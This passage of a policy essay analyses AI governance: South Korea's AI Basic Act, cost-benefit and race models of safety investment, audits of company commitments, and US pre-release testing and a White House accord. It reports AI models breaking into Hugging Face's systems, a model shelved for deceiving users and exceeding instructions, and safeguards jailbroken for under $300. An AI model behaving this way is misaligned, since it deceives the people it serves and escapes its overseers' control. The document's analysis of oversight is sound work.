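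Critics disagree about whether South Korea's AI Basic Act covers too much or too little. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* describes complaints that the law's high-risk category is too narrow and that the government's draft decree added no new sectors. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects to broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". Both criticisms could be right, since a broad definition of AI can catch harmless software while a short list of high-risk uses leaves out dangerous ones.

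The South Korean ministry responded to pressure for a lighter regime by changing the detailed rules instead of the Act. Sangchul Park (2026) argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that this turned a law to protect the people AI affects into one that protects "users", including companies that deploy AI. Developers therefore have to protect sophisticated customers who often control the system themselves. At a waterworks, the utility might get that protection while the households drinking the water do not. South Korea's presidential council on AI has since called for amendments to the Act.

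Another gap concerns systems that companies build for themselves. The lawyer Kang Ji-won raised it at a Seoul seminar in November 2026, according to the technology news report *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026). Kang gave the example of a bank that assesses loans with its own AI. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act. Kang claimed only that the wording leaves room for this argument, not that the law exempts the bank. A water utility that wrote its own dosing software might make the same argument, since it provides water.

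South Korea has a nuclear-armed adversary on its border, but its AI Basic Act contains little about hostile attacks. The Act doesn't apply to AI used solely for defence or national security, according to NYCU, a university in Taiwan. In August 2026, ten legislators proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the Act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and too little on cyber threats from powerful models. Their bill was one of nine to amend the Act in six weeks (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). In November, the government's AI strategy committee decided to pursue separate legislation for defence and security (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

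A binding law left out local risks, including some that voluntary guides covered. Four frameworks are a small sample, but they suggest that frameworks omit local risks because they are general, not because they are voluntary. Risks may even be easier to include in a voluntary text, because listing them doesn't require anyone to spend money. In South Korea, people fight over each definition because it determines who has to spend money.

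Once someone notices that a text omits a risk, it matters more whether the text is legally binding. South Korea's government can add a new high-impact field by presidential decree, and companies in that field will then have legal duties. ASEAN's guide is voluntary, so even if ASEAN adds a paragraph on the risk, the operator that most needs to read it may not do so.

### Small regulators and shared rules

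A country with four AI auditors has a decent case for soft rules. If it passes a broad law, those four may spend their time answering questions about which chatbots it covers. Conscientious companies will pay to comply, while careless ones will soon learn that they won't be inspected. A guide costs little, can change as the government learns, and doesn't commit the state to anything it can't deliver. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly, gave a related warning at the Seoul seminar that Kim covered. He thinks the present law has gaps in liability and compensation, but he wants the social and economic effects of any new rule assessed before it is made.

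But a state with a small regulator could make rules compulsory for only the largest utilities and give the rest a guide. If six of the 120 utilities serve most of the population, auditing those six every year takes 36 of the 176 person-weeks available. ASEAN members can also choose binding rules. Sangchul Park notes that Vietnam's binding AI law took effect in March 2026.

Small states also have little power over foreign developers. Suppose testing a model in the Lao language costs $300,000 and the developer earns $200,000 a year from customers in Laos. If Laos alone makes the test compulsory, the developer may leave, and utilities would lose a service they depend on. Developers would find it much harder to leave if many countries shared the requirement.

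This is one argument for common international principles. Another is the cost to companies of following different rules in every country. In Shim (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that rules which vary by country discourage investment, and it favours international standards. AWS would benefit from such standards as a seller, but ASEAN also wants its members to align with international bodies to support trade. Sangchul Park, who does not sell cloud services, likewise recommends international industry standards as a better source of flexibility than vague legal duties.

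Countries that adopt a shared standard risk adopting its gaps too. If the shared safety test is in English, every country that uses it will leave the same languages untested. A common rule can avoid this by specifying the method and letting each country fill in the local details. "Test the model in every language the control room uses, and report each result separately" could apply unchanged in Oslo and Nairobi. So could "Set the response time from the smallest grid that the plant might have to run on," which would allow seconds on an island grid and minutes on a continental one. Neighbours could share the cost of testing in Lao or Khmer, and perhaps the auditors, but each country would still need someone at the plant who knows which languages the night shift speaks.

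## Why companies keep or break promises that nobody enforces

An operator that knows exactly what its plant needs still has to decide whether to pay for it. Some managers will pay because they think it is right. For the rest, and for anyone who has to justify the spending to shareholders, a simple calculation predicts a good deal. Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of a failure by d. If a failure would cost the company L, the safeguard pays for itself when:

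d × L > c

Suppose a utility could add an independent shut-off to its AI-controlled pumps for $2 million a year, which would lower the yearly chance of a serious failure by 2 percentage points. A failure would cost society $500 million, including $50 million borne by the utility. The shut-off would then be worth $10 million a year to society (0.02 × $500 million) but only $1 million to the utility (0.02 × $50 million), so the utility would lose $1 million a year by installing it.

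A fine for not having the shut-off could change the utility's decision. The expected fine only has to make up the missing $1 million a year, which is much less than the external cost. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching the utility in any given year, a fine of $10 million is just enough, because 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million. If they have a 50 per cent chance, $2 million is enough. If the authority can fine the utility only after a failure, the fine has to be $50 million, because the shut-off lowers the chance of paying it by only 2 percentage points. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would make up only $2,000 of the missing $1 million a year.

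All this assumes that the utility knows d, and with a new technology it probably doesn't. If the managers believe that the shut-off lowers the risk by 4 points, they expect to break even without any fine. If they believe it lowers the risk by only half a point, the fine has to be $17.5 million for them to break even. Voluntary guidance has its best chance of working on its own when managers have underestimated their own risk, because correcting that estimate can make a safeguard worth buying. Guidance can't do much about the $450 million that falls on other people.

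### What could replace the fine

Without a fine, the utility needs some other reason worth $1 million a year to keep its promise. Reputation can be one. The expected loss is calculated as it would be for a fine, by multiplying the chance that people find out by the profit the company loses when they do. A water utility may lose very little because its customers can't switch to another supplier. A frontier developer should care more, since its customers could move to a rival within weeks.

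But somebody has to find out whether a company kept its promise, and that costs money. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this with developers who choose whether to pay for safety, users who choose whether to adopt the product, and commentators who advise the users. Some commentators investigate and pass the cost on to users, while others make recommendations at random. If users won't pay for the investigation, they can't tell which developers skimped on safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, tries to provide this information by grading companies in public, hoping to create enough reputational pressure to offset the commercial pressure to put profit ahead of safety.

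Customers can also demand safeguards, but they mostly demand ones that protect their own interests. A hospital that rents a model will ask about outages and patient data, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger attack a water system. Some customers want fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused.

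Insurers profit when failures don't happen, but they count only the losses they would have to pay, which limits how well they can substitute for a regulator. If an insurer covers the utility's own $50 million loss, the shut-off saves the insurer $1 million a year, so it can offer a discount of up to that amount. The utility had already counted that $1 million, so the discount gives it no new reason to buy the shut-off. Without the discount, insurance makes matters worse, because a fully insured utility loses nothing in a failure. Insurers can't create legal liability, but if courts would also make the utility pay for everyone else's $450 million, and the insurer covered that too, the discount could reach $10 million a year and the utility would buy the shut-off.

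The remaining possible reason to keep a promise is the threat of legislation. Halfteck reasons that a company will spend up to the expected cost of the law it hopes to avert, but this treats the industry as one company. Suppose a law would cost each of 40 utilities $50 million, and that its chance of passing this year would fall by 10 percentage points if all 40 installed shut-offs. Each utility would save an expected $5 million, easily enough to justify the expense. But one utility acting alone lowers the chance by perhaps a quarter of a point, which is worth $125,000 to it, and it benefits from the other 39 shut-offs whether or not it buys its own. The chemical industry tried to solve this problem by regulating itself after the Bhopal disaster of 1984.

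With six companies instead of 40, each one's share is about 1.7 points, worth some $830,000, which nearly closes the gap. So a threat of legislation should work better on a handful of frontier developers than on thousands of waterworks. Those developers now face such a threat. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require every AI company to keep a working way to turn off, slow or pause its models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu wants Congress to pass it this year, but President Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation makes that less likely, which weakens the threat.

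### A race in which cutting corners pays

The utility's calculation leaves out competitors, but a rival's actions may matter more to a developer than the cost of a safeguard. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing to dominate a market. In its main example, the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed. In each round, a developer either works safely, which costs it 1 unit, or skips precautions, which costs nothing and moves it along 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market income of 4 units a round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, which they split if they tie. A developer that skips precautions also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

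If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| A developer that... | Against a safe rival | Against a rival that cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| cuts corners | 76.2 | 38.5 |

If both developers work safely, each earns 51 per round, which is half the prize spread over 100 rounds, plus half the market income, minus the cost of safety. A developer that cuts corners while its rival works safely earns an average of 76.2, because it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time but loses it all in half of cases. Cutting corners earns a developer more whatever its rival does, but when both do it, each gets 38.5 instead of 51.

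This conflict appears only at middling levels of risk. Because the prize is so much larger than the income from each round, two simple formulas give the boundaries, where s is the speed advantage from cutting corners:

- Below a disaster risk of 1 − 1/s (33 per cent when s is 1.5), both developers do better if both cut corners, and they do.
- Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) (33 to 78 per cent), both would do better if both worked safely, but cutting corners spreads as developers copy whoever is earning more.
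- Above 1 − 1/(3s), cutting corners is so dangerous that safe work spreads without any help.

The lower boundary comes from comparing two developers who cut corners with two safe ones. Those who cut corners finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster, so they earn more on average when s × (1 − risk) is greater than 1.

A regulator that punishes everyone who cuts corners will therefore do good when the risk is moderate and harm when it is low. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, two developers who cut corners average 61.6 each, compared with 51 for two safe ones, so a penalty that makes them both choose safety leaves each 10.6 worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only at moderate risk, but would have to know the risk in advance. Early in a technology's life, the regulator usually lacks the data, and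 once the data exist, the technology may be too widespread to change.

The argument has a large gap for critical infrastructure because its model measures social welfare by what the developers earn and leaves out harm to anyone else. In the utility example, outsiders lost nine times as much as the operator. If the same ratio held in the race, two developers cutting corners would benefit society only if the chance of disaster were below about 3 per cent, rather than 33. The developers would behave as before, because none of the extra harm falls on them. So the warning about over-regulation, though serious for a photo-editing app, carries little weight for software that doses chlorine.

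### What a commitment adds to the race

Han and colleagues instead propose letting developers choose whether to make a promise. Before the race, each can offer to work safely, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that declines can cut corners without penalty. If a developer commits and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. In the main example, the punishment can reduce its speed from 1.5 times normal to half of normal. A partner that punishes may lose some speed too.

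Five strategies then compete in the model. Developers who commit to safety can keep their word, keep it and also punish cheats, or cheat. Those who refuse to commit can either cut corners openly or work safely anyway. At low risk, developers who openly cut corners win out, which is the best result by the model's measure. At middling risk, those who commit and punish cheats dominate across much of the range. At high risk, developers work safely without needing a commitment. Punishing everyone who cuts corners leads to a worse result at low risk, because it penalizes developers who are open about taking risks along with those who break a promise.

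Han and colleagues' paper, whose title begins "Voluntary safety commitments", models commitments that are enforced, so it doesn't support pledges like the ones companies gave the White House in 2023. Developers in the model join voluntarily, but someone catches and punishes every developer that joins and then cheats. When punishing a cheat reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, cheats can survive, and Han and colleagues conclude that participants need an effective way to punish violators. Their scheme is therefore closer to the Data Privacy Framework than to CISA's principles. The model also assumes that a partner can see when a developer has cut corners, but nobody outside a company can reliably see how it protects its model weights.

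A second catch is that, in the main version, developers who are willing to commit work safely only if their rival commits too, and cut corners if it refuses. Han and colleagues got similar levels of safety when they made these developers work safely whatever the rival did, so the result doesn't seem to depend on retaliation. But a real company that makes its safeguards conditional on its rivals' may end up without them, leaving the public to bear the risk from both companies.

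*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) notes that these models mostly treat developers as either always safe or always unsafe. In related work, the conflict between private and collective interest shrank when some developers had far more connections and influence than others, which reduced the need for regulation. The AI industry is unequal in that way, but its largest companies may not set a good example.

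A binding rule can serve the same purpose as a mutual promise. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a legal minimum for safety makes the product safer and leaves both companies better off, because it commits each to an investment that neither would have made alone. Companies in that position should welcome the rule. But for some ways of splitting the profits, a low minimum on the second company leads the developer to spend less on safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would be with no rule. A waterworks that buys adapted software would depend on two such companies.

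Real people behave less predictably than the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race in pairs. Unsafe work moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players with a 90 per cent maximum chose unsafe work about as often as those with a 60 per cent maximum. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk did little to predict their choices either.

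The best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe work was what the opponent had just done. If the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, the odds that the player would do so rose by roughly 80 to 90 per cent, other things being equal. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. That effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and missed significance in another. Both findings were also exploratory, since the two comparisons the researchers had planned in advance found nothing. And a setback in this game hurt only the player who had it. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that bigger penalties alone would make developers careful. Developers may also need to see that their rivals are being careful.

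### What sixteen companies could show for their promises

The 2023 White House commitments are the best-documented case of AI companies making promises that nobody enforced. Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for public evidence from the company itself, up to the end of 2024. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

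The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest average, at 17 per cent. (Parts of the paper give 23 per cent, because Palantir gets full marks for this commitment in its tables but zero in its text.) Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. Labelling AI-generated sound and images averaged 92 per cent, partly because half of the companies didn't make models that generate them, and most of those got full marks because they had nothing to label.

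The details fit the calculation at the start of this section fairly well, since companies had the most evidence of keeping the promises that helped them sell. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only five published the results of safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving a federal institute access to their models.

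But these scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do, so a company that kept a commitment without publishing evidence can still get a zero. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

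The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum may help its members keep their promises, since it publishes technical advice on doing so. It may also be that large companies that the press watches closely both join forums and publish more.

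A company's own account of its progress doesn't settle whether it kept a promise. Salesforce counted its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, towards the commitment on outside reporting. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because Salesforce hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Without a binding rule, there was no official to decide which of them was right, so the company and its critics could each go on using their own definition.

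A later set of promises is easier to test because one of them was to publish something. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies signed, and eight of them had still not published a framework about a year and a half later. Those eight can't use secrecy as an excuse, since they had promised to publish. The other twelve kept that promise even though they faced no penalty for breaking it, but writing a document is one of the easier things a company can promise.

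### What the newer scorecards add

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The best grade for "existential safety", which covers preparation for systems that could exceed human abilities, was a D+.

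These grades deserve some caution. The institute relies mainly on public documents and assumes that what companies tell it is true. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, and the experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders are well known for sharing that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, and argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. A reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely could reasonably raise most of these grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since the same people judged every company.

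The index is also a rough test of whether public grading works. Of the eight companies that had grades from the previous edition, one improved (Meta), four got worse and three stayed the same. Strong reputational pressure should have raised more grades, although the graders may have become stricter as models became more dangerous. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and so is not a neutral source, told Axios that the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. But xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, didn't answer this one.

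Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards without relying on its documents. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

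This matches the order in the Future of Life Institute's index for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not at all for Google, since Google DeepMind had the third-best grade. Four models are too few for a general conclusion, and the test covered one type of safeguard, while the index covers dozens of practices. But a utility choosing a model would learn more about its resistance to attackers from the $300 figure than from the C grade.

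### A pledge withdrawn and a model shelved

Two decisions in 2026 show companies under the kind of pressure the race model describes. Anthropic had committed to pause development if its safeguards fell too far behind its models, regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling increasingly dangerous systems. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

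There is a reasonable argument for what Anthropic did. A developer that works safely while its rival cuts corners gets 0.6 in the table above, the worst result, and the rival wins the race. The developer's caution may therefore not make the public any safer. Anthropic also maintains that its commitment to scaling safely hasn't changed. In August it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

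However, the pledge mattered only because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. Anyone who relied on it was trusting a document that the company could rewrite without asking a regulator and with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. The pledge also lasted only until models were becoming dangerous enough that a pause might be needed, which is when we would expect an unenforced promise to be least reliable.

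Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support it. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. No company has promised to move first, or said what would trigger a pause or who would judge. In Han and colleagues' terms, they are developers who will commit if their rivals do. Their offers may be sincere, but they may also be easy to make while no such agreement exists. Either way, the companies are asking for verification before they will trust one another, so it would be odd for them to argue that unenforced promises are enough.

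By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. No law required OpenAI to cancel the launch, and doing so meant holding back a model that the company had expected to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

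This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss that nobody can impose on it. How far it generalises depends on why OpenAI did it, and several of the pressures that can substitute for a fine also favoured that decision. A model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions is a bad product, so much of the harm would have come back to OpenAI through its customers. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell instead, having launched it earlier the same month. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, the Hugging Face break-in was recent, and Congress had a bill before it.

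OpenAI's staff mattered too. Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left, including the previous head of safety systems. When the company paused some of its work in August, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. Few water utilities would worry as much about losing employees.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is a useful comparison. In early August the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyberattack abilities, the highest level in its own safety framework. It expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It released the model on 3 September, after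 concluding that Astra did reach the critical level and significantly strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose misuse would mainly hurt other people's systems, with extra protections. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would have hurt its own customers. The incentive calculation predicts both decisions, but a conscientious company would also have made them if the protections were good and the faults were hard to fix. Two decisions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the people best placed to know work for OpenAI.

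Freedman told Axios that how long such restraint lasts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify internally that their models behave as intended. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group, so that the next decision depends less on who is in charge. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because *The Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation and OpenAI then confirmed it. If another company had sold a model that did just as badly in private tests, the press might never have learned of the results.

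## Who checks AI companies, and what they are allowed to see

Private test results protect the public only if someone outside the company sees them and can act on them. In 2026 the United States set up two voluntary systems for outside checks. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can let the government test their most capable models before release. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to have outside auditors assess their safety controls.

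### Thirty days with an unreleased model

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs federal agencies and imposes no duties on companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director consults other officials and decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before the model's general release.

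The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that Trump had refused to sign an earlier version because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China.

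A short test will find common faults more easily than rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts at a task. Testers who run the task 500 times have a 61 per cent chance of missing the fault, and they need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Computers can do 3,000 runs quickly, so the testers would probably spend most of the 30 days working out which tasks to try. If customers later run the task a million times a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day.

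Officials finished a more detailed framework at the end of July but haven't published it, and most of what the public knows about it comes from people who heard about it in White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it defines neither phrase clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but any serious finding would arrive when a delay costs the company most.

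The tests mainly measure hacking ability. A White House official said they check whether a model can find vulnerabilities and penetrate external networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* (2026). These are important dangers for a power company, but they aren't the only ones. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and a test of hacking ability could easily miss both faults.

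The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release arguably matters most for these because, unlike with a closed model, the developer can't correct or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models. Chinese developers of open models are unlikely to take part. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which matter little to a company in Beijing.

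The government may not have enough people for the work either. The order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the tests, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third. The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that has tested models since the Biden administration. Officials told CAISI to take down a recent announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had also been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

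### What happens to a company that declines

The order sets no penalty for a company that declines, and it rules out using its section on frontier models to create a compulsory licence. Developers still have reason to be nervous. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive relied on export-control powers that no one had previously used to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit that is suing for the framework's release. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

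Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. The suspension can't have been a penalty for refusing to join the framework, because officials didn't finish the framework until seven weeks later. The Center for American Progress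 also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, any developer thinking of declining a review now knows that the government can take its best product off the market in an afternoon.

This pressure probably increases participation, which a voluntary scheme needs. But companies get fewer protections than a formal licence could give them. A licensing law could set out the criteria, a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would be a durable solution,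 because a later administration can easily undo executive measures.

### The dispute over the unpublished framework

In early August, White House staff went through the framework with a few companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that weren't invited still don't know what is in it. Smaller and open-source developers worry that rules written this way will favour the largest closed-source developers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

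Protect Democracy requested the text from four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued them on 1 September. Eight days later, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it in a letter posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories range politically from Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but not the standards, the structure or how the review operates.

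On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found. This was despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the 30 records:

| What the government withheld | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
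|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, cited as covering the framework's legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cyber law; confidential business information |

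Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November, and the framework remained secret.

The index does show that the government was clearing trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete, and was still doing so in mid-September. It drew the partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. So the system is in use, and developers have some influence over who gets early access.

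The grounds for secrecy are harder to assess. In August an unnamed White House official defended not publishing the framework by saying the government needn't "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. By October the government was relying on an exemption for classified information. Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or the first official may have been speaking imprecisely.

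Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing which official makes a decision, how long it takes or how a company can object. Several competing companies have already heard what is in the framework, so the secrecy mainly affects smaller developers, Congress and the public, who can't tell whether officials are following their own rules.

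### What outside testers can find

Britain's experience suggests that voluntary testing doesn't have to be so secret. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that companies choose to share and publishes some of the results. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed for one kind of attack rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an estimated 40-fold improvement. The report also found that models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

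In April 2026 the institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities led to the June order. This version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

These findings are more useful to a utility than a developer's assurance that its safeguards are strong. The 40-fold improvement shows that a developer can make an attacker's work much harder, but the weaknesses in every system are a reason not to rely on the developer alone. A developer could publish the same figures, but it would have an interest in choosing the flattering ones. The institute has less reason to do that, although it depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

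That access may also depend on the US government. In October it was still unclear whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, a secret voluntary system could block some of the best public evidence about American models.

### Four layers of checks inside a company

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is mainly about how a company controls its models. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed it, along with OpenAI's president. It is two pages long and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump called it morally binding.

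The accord describes four layers of checks. Suppose a developer wants to ensure its model never breaks into outside computers during testing, as several companies' models did in 2026.

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the model during training and use, for example by recording every connection it makes and blocking any to an unapproved address. The controls should also cover risks from biology and chemistry.
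- **An internal review team.** Other employees check that the controls work. They might stage a forbidden connection to see whether anyone notices, and then make sure that somebody fixes what they find.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
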